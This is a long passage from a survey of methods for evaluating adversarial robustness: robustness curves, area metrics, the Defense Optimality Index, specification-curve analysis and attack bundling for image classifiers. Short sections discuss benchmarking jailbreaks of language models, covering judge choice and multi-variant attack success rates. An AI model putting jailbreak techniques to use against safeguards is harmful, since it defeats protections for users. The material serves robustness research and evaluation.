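They found the same sensitivity in trained networks. One CIFAR-10 model, trained against ℓ2 perturbations, is more robust than a model trained against both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ when tested at ℓ∞ 2/255, but less robust when tested at ℓ2 0.1. Both settings are typical in the literature. The curves for the two norms look broadly alike, so a reader who saw only these two points might conclude that the ranking depends on the norm more than it does.

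Göpfert and colleagues proved that, for any classifier, robust accuracy at the same numerical ε is never higher under ℓ∞ than under ℓ2 or ℓ1, because every perturbation within the ℓ2 or ℓ1 limit is also within the ℓ∞ limit. Showing robustness under ℓ∞ is therefore enough in principle, but the guarantee is weak in practice. An ℓ∞ result at 8/255, or 0.031, covers ℓ2 perturbations only up to 0.031, while the usual ℓ2 test on CIFAR-10 allows 0.5.

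### The area under the curve

One way to rank crossing curves is to compare the areas under them. The area has a simple meaning. Each image adds 1/n to the height of the curve from ε = 0 until its own distance d(x), so it adds d(x)/n to the area. Summing over all the images gives the mean distance:

area under the curve = ∫ ρ(ε) dε = (1/n) × (sum of d(x) over all n images)

For model A the distances add up to 82, so the area is 8.2. For model B they add up to 69, so the area is 6.9, and A ranks higher.

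That result depends on how far the horizontal axis runs. If it stops at 10/255, any longer distance counts as 10. Four of A's images then count as 10 each, which lowers its area to 6.6, below B's unchanged 6.9. The models tie if the axis stops at 5/255 or 11/255, B wins if it stops anywhere between, and A wins otherwise. A's lead on the full axis therefore comes from perturbations larger than 11/255, against which it classifies at most 30% of the images correctly.

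Dividing the area under the curve by the length of the axis gives the average robust accuracy against an attacker whose ε is equally likely to be any value up to the limit. With a limit of 20/255, that average is 41% for A and 34.5% for B. A test at one ε puts all the weight on that value. Weighting all values equally, as the area does, is also an assumption about the attacker, and few threat models would give 19/255 as much weight as 2/255.

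The data can help set the limit. Risse and colleagues measured the shortest ℓ∞ distance between two images of different classes and found 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 (about 69/255) and 0.07 for a collection of German traffic signs. An attacker allowed that distance can turn one image of the closest pair into the other. Half the distance is enough to turn both into the same image, which no classifier can label correctly for both. An axis running to 0.3 is therefore reasonable for MNIST but far too long for the traffic signs. These distances describe only the closest pair in each collection, though, and most images could remain recognizable well beyond them.

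Large distances also dominate a mean. A classifier that labels every picture "cat" is wrong on 90% of the CIFAR-10 test images. On the 10% that are cats, no perturbation can change its answer, so its distance is infinite, and so is the area under its curve. Stopping the axis at the full pixel range, 255/255, makes the area finite, but at 25.5/255 it is still three times that of model A.

Researchers in certified robustness have met this problem in practice. A method called randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. A theorem guarantees that no perturbation below a certain ℓ2 size, the certified radius, can change that label. The standard summary is the average certified radius, with the radius of misclassified images counted as zero. It equals the area under a curve of provable accuracy, just as the mean distance equals the area under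 a security curve.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, proved that a classifier that always gives the same label can reach an arbitrarily high average radius if the researcher draws enough noisy copies. The number of copies caps the radius that the method can certify, much as the end of the axis caps a distance, and changing that number can reverse a ranking. Their example has two equally common classes and compares a classifier that always gives the same label with one that is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every image.

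| Noisy copies per image | Always the same label | Right on 90% of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

With more than 200 copies, the useless classifier always stays ahead. Sun and colleagues identified ten papers from 2020 to 2024 that trained or adapted their own models and claimed the best results so far. Seven of these based the claim on the average radius alone, without higher certified accuracy at every radius. The training methods that Sun and colleagues examined raised the average by improving on easy images while doing worse on hard ones than plain training with noise. To confirm this, they built a method that discards hard images during training, and it set a new record for the average radius on CIFAR-10. Making a model's safest images safer raises any mean, but the bias is stronger here than for ordinary distances because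 the certified radius grows very steeply as the classifier approaches perfect accuracy on the noisy copies.

A quantile avoids this. In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues propose reporting the largest ε at which no more than a stated share of the correctly classified images fail, for example 5%. They point out that a mean can mislead when distances vary widely, and that cutting it off at some ε brings back the choice of ε that the mean was meant to remove. By their measure B beats A, because the most fragile image that B classifies correctly has a distance of 6/255, against 2/255 for A. The measure ignores B's extra mistake on an unperturbed image. It also requires choosing a permitted error rate instead of ε, but Kielhöfer and colleagues argue that engineers routinely set such tolerances.

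### Thirty defenses at ten perturbation sizes

Scionis and colleagues carried out the largest test of whether rankings stay the same when ε changes. They attacked 20 CIFAR-10 defenses and 10 ImageNet defenses, each on a fixed set of 1,000 images, and ranked them by accuracy under AutoAttack at ten perturbation sizes. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defenses moved by at least five places over the range. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two.

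Those counts measure places, not percentage points, and a model can change places even when its robustness relative to the other models barely changes. At the standard ℓ2 size of 0.5, five of the CIFAR-10 models score between 64.2% and 65.8%. The best and worst of them differ by 16 images out of 1,000, so a model could move four places because of a gap that a different sample of test images might reverse. On ImageNet at 4/255, the top four models are within 2.6 points of one another. Places also mean little where all the curves converge. Three of the CIFAR-10 models already have 0% accuracy at the standard ℓ∞ size, and such ties become more common as ε grows.

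Some crossings are certainly real. Scionis and colleagues plot two pairs of models whose order reverses beyond the standard perturbation size, one on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 and one on ImageNet under ℓ∞. In the ImageNet pair, one model is well ahead at 4/255, by 54.1% to 45.3%. They observed no other reversal beyond the standard size under ℓ∞, which suggests that large reversals there are much rarer than the number of rank changes implies.

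### The Defense Optimality Index

Scionis and colleagues propose to replace the ranking at one ε with a ranking by area. They call the area under a model's curve AUREC, for "area under the robustness evaluation curve". *AttackBench* (2024) had already used area to score each attack's curve against the lowest curve from its pool. To rank defenses, Scionis and colleagues look for the highest curve instead. For each image they take the longest distance that any model in the pool achieves. The curve built from these distances is the defense frontier, and it describes an imaginary model that is as robust on every image as the best real one. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is then

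DOI of a model = (AUREC of the model) / (AUREC of the defense frontier)

with both areas measured from ε = 0 to the size at which the frontier reaches zero. A score of 100% would mean that the model matches the frontier everywhere.

The frontier reaches zero at the longest distance of any image on any model in the pool, so the axis never cuts off a distance, and each AUREC is a mean distance. A model's DOI is therefore its mean distance divided by the mean of each image's longest distance across the pool. If the lists for A and B give the ten images in the same order, the longest distances add up to 89, and the scores are 82/89, or 92%, for A and 69/89, or 78%, for B. If B's list is in the reverse order, they add up to 112, and the scores fall to 73% and 62%. The denominator is the same for every model in the pool, so ranking by DOI gives the same order as ranking by mean distance.

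Scionis and colleagues describe the result as independent of ε. The evaluator doesn't have to pick one size, and the result is harder to tune in favor of a particular model than a single ε. But it gives equal weight to every size up to a limit set by the pool of models. That limit could start to matter as new defenses arrive, because Scionis and colleagues plan to keep the reference pool fixed so that scores remain comparable. Suppose the fixed pool contained only model B and the axis stayed at B's limit of 10/255. A newly submitted model A would score 6.6/6.9, or 96%, and rank below B, although A's mean distance is longer.

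Under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, the ranking by area is almost the same as the usual one. Apart from three models tied at 0%, the only changes are that the top three models change order among themselves and two neighboring pairs swap. Under ℓ2 the differences are much larger, as a selection of the 20 models shows. These figures come from an ensemble of minimum-norm attacks with up to 12,000 queries per image.

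| Model (norms used in training) | Robust accuracy at ℓ2 = 0.5 | Place | DOI under ℓ2 | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C11 (ℓ2) | 77.1% | 1 | 82.0% | 1 |
| C2 (ℓ2) | 73.4% | 2 | 70.4% | 4 |
| C13 (ℓ2) | 73.3% | 3 | 74.2% | 2 |
| C19 (ℓ∞) | 70.3% | 5 | 59.5% | 8 |
| C8 (ℓ1) | 62.2% | 14 | 73.9% | 3 |
| C9 (ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞) | 58.9% | 15 | 60.4% | 7 |

C8 is 11 points behind C2 at the standard size but has the larger area under its curve, so its curve must be higher than C2's at some other sizes. The gap is too large for the reversal to be explained by a near-tie. Whether C8 should rank third or fourteenth depends on whether the user cares about perturbations of 0.5 or the whole range.

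Curves can also separate models that look equal at one perturbation size, as Bosman, Berger and colleagues point out in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*. At 4/255 under ℓ∞, two of the ImageNet models have accuracies of 46.1% and 45.3%, a difference of eight images, but the less accurate model has a DOI of 74.1%, compared with 65.9% for the other.

Scionis and colleagues caution that area does not show whether a model is stronger against small perturbations or large ones, so they advise practitioners to also consider where on the curve robustness matters most for their purpose. They treat area as a complement to comparing the curves directly, which is enough to rank two models when one curve is lower throughout. For example, C9's ℓ∞ curve after 4,000 queries per image is already below the curve that C6 reaches after 12,000. More queries could only lower C9's curve,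 so an evaluator can reject C9 early, whatever weight each ε deserves. This ranking is established only for this set of attacks, since a new attack that worked especially well on C6 could lower its curve too.

### Rankings across norms

The DOI ranks models separately for each norm, and the choice of norm can matter more than the choice of ε. The table shows where four CIFAR-10 models rank among the 20.

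| Model (norms used in training) | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 (ℓ∞) | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| C8 (ℓ1) | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| C9 (ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞) | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| C16 (ℓ0) | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

Even C9, trained against three norms at once, ranks only fifteenth under ℓ∞. Rankings vary less on ImageNet, where the same three models are in the top four under every norm.

Combining several kinds of attack into one score also requires choosing how to summarize the results, such as by the average or the worst case. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) tests 16 CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack, including color shifts and small spatial distortions, each at 20 strengths. It divides a model's accuracy in each setting by that of a reference network trained against that attack, then reports the average and the minimum of these ratios. The highest average is 67.8%, but the highest minimum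 is 3.3%, so every model has at least one setting where it reaches only a small fraction of the reference network's accuracy. The three models with the highest minimums rank fourth, fifth and sixth by average, and they have the lowest accuracy on unaltered images of all 16.

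## How far does multiverse analysis carry over to adversarial attacks?

Social scientists can often analyze one dataset in many defensible ways to answer the same question. In 2016, psychologists proposed multiverse analysis, in which a researcher lists the reasonable options at each step of preparing the data, repeats the analysis under every combination, and reports all the results. Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, recount the original example, a disputed finding that women's political preferences depend on their menstrual cycle and relationship status. The finding depended heavily on which women the researchers counted as single.

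Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, developed a close relative that adds a standard plot and a statistical test. A specification is one complete way of doing the analysis, from the choice of observations to the statistical model. The method has three steps:

1. List every decision the analysis requires and the reasonable options for each, then form all the combinations and drop any that are invalid or redundant.
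2. Run them all and plot the estimates from smallest to largest, with a panel below that marks the choices behind each one.
3. Test whether the results, taken together, are more extreme than they would be if there were no effect.

A specification counts as reasonable if it fits the theory, is expected to be statistically valid and does not duplicate another. For example, log(x + 1) and log(x + 1.1) are so similar that only one should be included.

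### The hurricane example

Simonsohn and colleagues applied the method to a published claim that hurricanes with more feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take them less seriously. The original analysis left out the two deadliest storms and rated each name's femininity on an 11-point scale. A researcher could just as reasonably have kept one or both storms, or classified the names as male or female. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, list seven such decisions with 3, 4, 2, 2, 2, 6 and 3 options, which combine into 1,728 specifications.

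The estimated effect of a feminine storm name ranged from one fewer death to 12 more. Of the 1,728 specifications, 1,704 gave an effect in the predicted direction, but only 37 were statistically significant. The journal had already published four critiques proposing other specifications under which the effect disappeared, and Simonsohn and colleagues note that nearly 1,700 such critiques were possible.

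For the joint test, they shuffled the names among the storms 500 times, which removes any real link between names and deaths, and ran all 1,728 specifications on each shuffled dataset. At least 37 specifications were significant in 425 of the 500 shuffled datasets, so the real data's count of 37 was not unusual (p = 0.85, where a value below 0.05 would count as significant).

The shuffling matters because the specifications all use much the same storms, so their results tend to agree whether or not the effect is real. Almost 99% of the estimates had the predicted sign, but about 16% of the shuffled datasets showed at least that much agreement (p = 0.156). A finding from a field experiment with fictitious résumés did pass the test. In 85 of 90 specifications, applicants with distinctively Black names received significantly fewer callbacks, a count the shuffled data almost never matched (p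 < 0.002).

The method still requires judgment. Experts who disagree about which analyses are valid will draw different curves, and Simonsohn and colleagues think no algorithm could settle the disagreement. They aim to reduce the influence of arbitrary choices, such as the cut-off for an outlier, but not of choices that reflect a different theory. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, add that choosing which decisions to vary is also a researcher degree of freedom, so they recommend registering the list in advance.

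### Optimizers, batch sizes and fairness scores

Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, suggested applying multiverse analysis to hyperparameters, the settings a researcher fixes before training a model. They argued that a result is not robust if it holds for only some reasonable choices of these settings.

A year later, Bell and colleagues tested a claim by Wilson and colleagues that plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum outperforms Adam, a popular optimizer that adapts its steps to each weight. They trained the same image classifier on CIFAR-10 with both optimizers. They varied the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, from 0.0001 to 1, and also varied a small constant in Adam that keeps its calculations stable. They could not test every value of these continuous settings, so they ran batches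 of 32 combinations and fitted a statistical model to predict the results in between. They chose each new batch to reduce the model's uncertainty the most, rather than to find the highest accuracy.

SGD did better over a wide range of learning rates above about 0.001, and Adam did better below it. The learning rate accounted for about 99% of the variation and Adam's constant for almost none. Two earlier replications had eliminated SGD's advantage by also tuning that constant. Bell and colleagues call this proof by existence, since one setting where Adam does at least as well is enough to refute a general claim that SGD is better. One such setting doesn't show how the two optimizers usually compare, but the multiverse analysis does.

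Their other study examined training with large batches, in which the model processes many examples at each step. Researchers had often found that models trained this way do worse on new data. Bell and colleagues made 224 training runs with three networks and three datasets, and excluded 124 that failed or did not fit the training data closely. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, accuracy held up as long as the learning rate rose with the batch size. The formal evidence that batch size and learning rate interact was weak. The odds were less than 2 to 1, or about 3 to 1 without the third dataset, on which no model learned anything useful.

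*One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2024) applies multiverse analysis to fairness. Its models predict which low-income Americans have public health insurance. Nine design decisions, such as whether to use race as an input and how to group ages, gave 61,440 combinations. The fairness score is the larger of two gaps between racial groups, one in the share of insured people the model identifies and the other in the share of uninsured people it wrongly labels as insured. A score of 0 is perfectly fair and 1 is completely unfair.

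In a separate grid, Simson and colleagues varied only how they scored a finished model. They could compare the majority with all minorities together or with each group separately, include or leave out certain small groups, and test on any of seven populations, such as everyone, only Los Angeles or only citizens. This gives 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 ways to score one model. They found that the same model could get vastly different scores, so a dishonest developer could make a discriminatory model look fair without changing it.

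Some of those 28 scores measure different quantities, though. A score for Los Angeles can differ from the score for the whole country without either being wrong, because they measure fairness in different places. In *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*, Saraceno and Calcagnì (2026) formally require all the specifications in a multiverse to estimate the same quantity, or at least comparable ones. Otherwise the spread may come from differences in what is being estimated rather than uncertainty about its value.

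### Sorting the choices behind an attack

An attack grid usually breaks that condition, because its axes relate differently to the definition of robust accuracy. The norm and ε are part of the definition, so changing either one changes the quantity being measured. The images are a sample from a larger population. The attack's loss, step size and restarts are not part of the definition and affect only how well a researcher finds the worst case.

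| Choices | What they change | How to combine the results |
|---|---|---|
| Norm, ε, what the attacker knows | The question | Keep them apart and show them side by side |
| Algorithm, loss, step size, iterations, restarts | The search for the worst case | Take the strongest result for each example |
| Test examples, random seeds | The sample | Give an estimate with an interval |

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports a model trained against ℓ2 attacks that keeps 62.1% accuracy under the strongest single ℓ2 attack in its results and 28.3% under all the ℓ∞ attacks together. The average, about 45%, would be the accuracy against an attacker who chooses between the norms at random with equal probability, but few threat models assume this. A more realistic attacker can use either norm freely, so the choice of norm becomes part of the search, and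 an image is robust only if the model classifies it correctly under both kinds of attack.

The same reasoning applies to the effort put into an attack. More iterations normally just improve the search for adversarial examples, but if the threat model caps the number of queries, the cap helps define the question being studied.

A successful attack can also be evidence about stronger attackers. An attack that succeeds at one ε also counts as a success at every larger ε, and an attacker with full access to the model can do anything an outsider can. This is why Square Attack belongs in AutoAttack's white-box score even though it uses no gradients. But an outsider's failure is poor evidence that an attacker with full access would fail.

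Evaluating attacks on language models also requires a judge, which is the rule, classifier or model that decides whether a response counts as a successful attack. The choice of judge is part of the question being asked, because taking the strongest result over several judges would favor the one that most readily counts a response as a success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), an attack that just repeats the same harmful requests appears to succeed 100% of the time if the judge only looks for refusal phrases, but 50% of the time if a language model assesses the answers.

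### Why the strongest result counts

Suppose a researcher attacks the ten images used for model A with three configurations, all at 8/255. The first is the attack from the earlier examples, the second is the weaker version of that attack, which needs perturbations twice as large, and the third uses a different loss.

| Configuration | Images it breaks | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 50% |
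| Weaker version | 1, 2, 3 | 70% |
| Different loss | 1, 2, 6 | 70% |
| Strongest result for each image | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 40% |

Robust accuracy averages 63% across the three configurations, but six of the ten images have a known adversarial example, so the true figure is at most 40%. This is lower than the accuracy under any single configuration because the third breaks an image that the other two don't. Combining results this way at every ε gives the attack frontier, a curve that counts an example as robust only if no attack in a stated pool breaks it.

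The difference can be large in practice. The 2019 paper on multiple perturbation models also includes a model trained against ℓ1 attacks, with 73.3% accuracy on unaltered images. Four ℓ∞ attacks left very different shares of images correctly classified:

| ℓ∞ attack on the ℓ1-trained model | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|
| One version of PGD | 29.8% |
| FGSM, which takes a single step | 12.7% |
| Momentum iterative method | 0.7% |
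| PGD from the Foolbox software library | 0.6% |
| All the ℓ∞ attacks together | 0.2% |

The average of the four attacks is 11%, which might suggest that the model has some protection left. It has almost none.

Extreme bounds analysis, which Edward Leamer proposed in 1983, is an older method from economics with a similar logic. It counts a relationship as robust only if it is statistically significant in every model tried. This rule is harsh for regressions, because one badly chosen model can disqualify a sound finding. A badly chosen attack cannot discredit a robust classifier in the same way, because anyone can check a successful attack, however it was found, by measuring the perturbation and running the classifier on the altered image.

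This check is less simple if the model's answers are random. Suppose a defense adds noise and mislabels any image 5% of the time, whether or not it is attacked. If a researcher tries 100 useless configurations on each image and counts a single error as a success, about 99% of the images will appear broken. The researcher should therefore rerun each supposed adversarial example with fresh noise before adding it to the frontier. Language models raise a similar problem. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* leaves open how many of the extra successes from repeated attempts reflect real weaknesses and how many are incoherent answers that happen to pass the judge.

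### Examples and random seeds

Test images are a sample, so the appropriate summary is the share that survives attack, with an interval for sampling error. Neither the result on the worst image nor a list of results for every image is a useful summary.

Random seeds are harder to classify because they can serve two purposes. An attacker who restarts from several random points and keeps the best perturbation is searching, and the best result counts. A researcher who repeats the whole evaluation with new seeds is measuring how much the published figure depends on luck. Croce and Hein did this for defenses with randomized predictions, running AutoAttack five times and reporting the mean and standard deviation. With a deterministic model, any success from a repeated run is also a real adversarial example, so it should be added to the frontier.

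### The missing null hypothesis

The joint test from specification-curve analysis has no direct counterpart for attack configurations. The test requires simulating data without the effect, as shuffling the hurricanes' names does. For an attack, the natural null hypothesis would be that the model is robust on a given image at a given ε. One verified success disproves this, even if 1,727 other configurations fail. If all 1,728 fail, the failures don't give a p-value, because the configurations may share a weakness such as a vanishing gradient. Shuffling the data cannot show whether an untried attack would succeed.

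Regression estimates and attack results also err in different ways. A reasonable estimate of the hurricane effect may be too high or too low, and we can't tell from the results alone which of the 1,728 estimates is closest to the truth. Every attack on a fixed set of images gives an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy on them, so the lowest result is always the closest. A weak attack may have been reasonable to try, but its failure on an image is no longer evidence of robustness once another attack has broken that image.

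This reverses the standard that Bell and Kampman set for hyperparameters, where a claim that one optimizer is better should hold under most reasonable settings. One working attack setting is enough to show that a model is vulnerable. It is an existence proof, like the replications that found settings where Adam caught up. A claim that a model is robust must hold under every attack setting, including those missing from the grid.

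Shuffling is still useful for comparing two models on the same images. A researcher can swap the two models' results on randomly chosen images, repeat this many times, and count how often the gap is at least as large as the observed one. This tests whether the gap could be due to the choice of images, but not whether the attacks were strong enough.

### What an average can still describe

An average over configurations does have a meaning, which is the expected result for someone who picks a configuration at random from the list. That says little about a capable attacker, but it can help to describe the attack itself. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) measured how much careful tuning several attacks need. The researchers ran each attack with eight settings and five repetitions, kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image, and used the result as a baseline.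 They then reduced the tuning:

- With one setting instead of eight, their new attacks did only about 4% worse, much like PGD and the widely used Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack.
- With one setting and one repetition, the loss was about 15% to 19%.
- Moving their attacks' main setting a hundredfold from its best value cost less than 15%, while a tenfold change cost the C&W attack almost 50%.

These figures are useful to someone choosing an attack with little time to tune it. They would not justify reporting an average as the model's robustness, which is why the paper takes the smallest perturbation first.

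Sensitivity can also depend on the model. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defenses for agents that learn by trial and error, using 432 configurations of one attack. The strongest 5% against each defense (about 22 configurations) overlapped little with the strongest 5% against the others. A configuration that does well on average may therefore be a poor choice against a particular model, as Mura and colleagues warned for image classifiers.

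The weaker results in a grid can also expose a faulty attack. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) examines the evaluation of a defense called Sabre, where robust accuracy was higher after 100 iterations of PGD than after a single step of FGSM. A properly working iterative attack should beat a single-step one, so the comparison shows that something went wrong. Reporting only the lowest accuracy would have hidden this. The paper also criticizes the evaluation for using several nearly identical attacks instead of a strong adaptive one. The rule against redundant specifications in a specification curve addresses the same problem. Near-copies cannot raise the attack frontier, but they can shift an average and make a grid look more thorough than it is.

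### Reading the estimates or the specifications

Statisticians disagree about how to interpret a multiverse analysis even when every specification addresses the same question. Linde, Sun and Chan distinguish an estimate-centric reading, in which the distribution of results is meaningful by itself, from a specification-centric reading, in which each result must be interpreted together with the choices that produced it. They cite a review that found the estimate-centric reading in about a quarter of published multiverse analyses.

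Their main example is a multiverse of 3.6 billion specifications by Ganslmeier and Vlandas, who counted the significant results in each direction and concluded that political science findings lack robustness. Katrin Auspurg replied that many of the specifications were poorly justified, some because they violated the assumptions of regression. The results became more stable after most of the unjustified ones were removed. Ganslmeier and Vlandas responded that the method shows which decisions matter most, an emphasis closer to the specification-centric view.

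Linde, Sun and Chan take that view themselves. They warn of an "illusion of probability", in which readers assume that the most common estimate is the most likely to be right, although its frequency depends on which options the researcher happened to list. They propose a plot that repeatedly splits the specifications by whichever decision best separates high estimates from low ones, then removes the branches that explain little. For a reduced hurricane multiverse of 144 specifications, the plot's ten groups explain 91% of the variation. Only one group, defined by a particular combination of four choices, gives consistently negative estimates.

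The estimate-centric reading is especially misleading for attacks, because a model that withstands 95% of configurations may still fail on every image under the other 5%. The choices behind the results are more informative. With the level-set defense, for example, changing the loss sharply lowered accuracy, which points to a problem with the original loss's gradients. But the specification-centric position does not fit perfectly either, because the lowest result for each image matters however the attacker obtained it.

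The proposed plot would also need care because it identifies decisions that explain variation across the whole grid. If most configurations are weak, its branches could separate poor attacks from very poor ones and leave the few successful attacks in one group. Applying the plot to the strongest configurations, or to the images that only some attacks break, might be more useful.

### The nearest published examples

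As of December 2026, no published work appears to apply a specification curve, by that name, to a grid of adversarial attacks. Researchers have used the method for other tests of language models. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) plots 2,430 configurations of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency to adjust an estimate toward a recently seen number. The results ranged from the reverse of anchoring to anchoring much stronger than that seen in people, depending on the models, prompts and questions.

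*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) comes closer to security. The study ran six language models on four safety benchmarks, directly and through three kinds of scaffold, which is software that organizes how a model works on a task. The plan listed 29 researcher degrees of freedom. The main specification curve covered 18 specifications, which varied the benchmark, the model and the treatment of unreadable answers. An exploratory curve varied nine choices and covered 384 specifications.

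Two of the three choices in the main curve, the benchmark and the model, change the question being studied, so pooling results across them is risky because it can hide opposite effects. A scaffold that splits a task into pieces lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points overall. But on a benchmark of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the same scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points.

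The closest proposal for attacks themselves is by Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*. It concerns jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a language model answer requests it would normally refuse. Papers often compare a new jailbreak with a single configuration of an older one, although success rates vary substantially with settings such as the prompt template and the number of conversation rounds. Maple and colleagues want researchers to test as many variants as is practical, and to publish the success rate with a measure of its sensitivity to the choice of variant. They also propose Union Coverage, which measures what the variants achieve together.

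## What have large grids of attacks on image classifiers found?

The attack frontier counts an image as robust only if every attack in the pool fails on it. Reporting accuracy under the single strongest attack is less demanding and can give a higher figure. Suppose a researcher runs two attacks at 8/255 on ten images that the classifier labels correctly when they are not attacked.

| | Images it breaks | Robust accuracy |
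|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
| Attack 2 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 60% |
| Both together | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 40% |

Carlini and colleagues recommend combining the attacks image by image, and give a formula for each method. Let a(x) be the altered version of image x that attack a produces, and let f be 1 if the classifier still labels that version correctly and 0 if not. The right and wrong ways to combine the results are then:

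per-example minimum = mean over images x of (minimum over attacks a of f(a(x)))

best attack on average = minimum over attacks a of (mean over images x of f(a(x)))

The first gives 40% and the second 60%. The second describes an attacker who must use the same attack on every image, which few threat models require.

The two 60% figures alone don't determine the 40%. If both attacks had broken the same four images, the combined accuracy would be 60%, and if they had broken no image in common, it would be 20%. Researchers therefore have to keep each attack's result on each image to calculate the combined accuracy.

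Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, named the per-example approach "attack bundling" and added it to CleverHans, a software library of attacks. The two methods can give very different results. If 1,000 attacks each break a different one of 1,000 images, every attack alone leaves 99.9% accuracy, but all of them together leave 0%. Carlini and colleagues note that in practice the strongest single attack often comes very close to the combined result. In AutoAttack's figures for the defense trained with unlabeled data, all four attacks together broke just one more image in 10,000 than the best one did, but for k-winners-take-all the gap was almost two percentage points.

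Bundling assumes that the attacker can try several attacks on an image and then use the one that works. An attacker with a copy of the model can do this, but one who has to query a company's server might lose the account before finding an attack that works.

Goodfellow also objected to long tables of attacks as evidence for a defense, but considered them useful for diagnosis. For example, if a model resists gradient attacks but not attacks transferred from another model, its gradients are probably misleading. Carlini and colleagues similarly prefer a short table of diverse, carefully adapted attacks to a long one of similar, unadapted attacks. These objections apply less to the large grids described below, which are mainly meant to compare attacks.

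### 576 attacks from interchangeable parts

Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, observed that well-known attacks consist of much the same parts. Some parts, which they call the "surface", turn the model's gradients into a direction for the attack. Others, the "traveler", move the input along that direction.

| Part | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Loss (surface) | Cross-entropy, C&W loss, DLR, none | 4 |
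| Saliency map, which weights input values by their likely effect (surface) | Two published versions, none | 3 |
| Norm used to shape the gradient (surface) | ℓ0, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | 3 |
| Random starting point (traveler) | Yes, no | 2 |
| Change of variables, a formula that keeps pixel values in the valid range (traveler) | Yes, no | 2 |
| Optimizer (traveler) | Plain gradient descent, Adam, and those of APGD and FAB | 4 |

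Multiplying the options gives 576 attacks, 568 of them new. The eight existing ones include PGD, which uses cross-entropy, no saliency map, the ℓ∞ norm, a random start and plain gradient descent.

Sheatsley and colleagues tested the attacks on seven datasets. Three contain images: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. The other four describe phishing websites, malware and two sets of network traffic. For each dataset the researchers attacked an ordinary model and an adversarially trained one. They also extended the usual measure of an attack's cost by adding its running time:

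cost = perturbation size + θ × time

With θ = 0 only the perturbation counts, as in most research. They tried values of θ up to 2.

Their benchmark, the Pareto Ensemble Attack, takes the lowest accuracy that any attack achieves at each cost. An attack's score is the area between its own accuracy curve and the benchmark's, and a smaller area is better. None of the 576 attacks was the strongest at every cost.

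The Pareto Ensemble Attack compares whole attacks, not results for individual images. In the ten-image example it would give 60%, because each attack leaves 60% on its own. It therefore shows the most that any single attack from the grid can achieve, but an attacker who picks the best attack for each image can do better.

On the ordinary MNIST model, some of the new combinations beat every existing attack. Under ℓ2, the best needed half as much perturbation as the C&W attack to push accuracy below 1%, and C&W ranked 69th of 192. Under ℓ∞, the gain was only 8%, and PGD ranked 49th. The existing attack FAB and the similar DeepFool never pushed accuracy below 1%, so they ranked behind every attack that did, even though their curves fell almost vertically at tiny perturbation sizes. For this reason, Sheatsley and colleagues consider the perturbation needed to reach near-zero accuracy a crude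 measure and prefer the area under the curve.

### How far the best attack depends on the setting

To see whether a good attack stays good elsewhere, Sheatsley and colleagues compared rankings with Spearman's correlation. It is 1 when two rankings are identical, near 0 when they are unrelated and negative when one tends to reverse the other. They found that:

- Rankings carried over poorly from one norm to another, especially between ℓ0 and ℓ∞.
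- On MNIST, counting time barely affected the ℓ∞ rankings, but it changed the ℓ0 rankings as soon as θ rose above zero.
- Under ℓ∞, with time ignored, rankings carried over almost perfectly between MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and between the two network datasets.
- Rankings on CIFAR-10 did not carry over to any other dataset. The researchers attribute this to its much larger number of input values.

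Adversarial training could matter even more. On MNIST under ℓ2, with time ignored, the ten best attacks on the ordinary model had a median rank of 445th out of 576 on the adversarially trained one. Ten attacks picked at random would have a median rank of around 288th. A small pool of the best attacks on undefended models would therefore have been an unusually poor test of this defense.

The researchers also used the grid to test individual parts of the attacks. They made 1,690 comparisons of the form "loss A is better than loss B on this dataset", and about 90% were statistically significant under a strict threshold. In all 86 significant comparisons involving the change of variables, attacks did better without it. Random starts helped in 51 of 83 comparisons, but they worked poorly for ℓ0 attacks, because a random start alters many input values at once and uses up most of the allowed changes.

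The choice of loss again depended on the model. On CIFAR-10, cross-entropy beat DLR in about half of the paired comparisons on the ordinary model and in 96% on the adversarially trained one. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest that attacks work better when they use the loss the defender trained with. With the level-set defense, DLR was far stronger than cross-entropy, so neither loss is a safe default. These comparisons show how a typical attack with a given part performs, but not whether the strongest attack contains that part.

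### More than 100 implementations under one query limit

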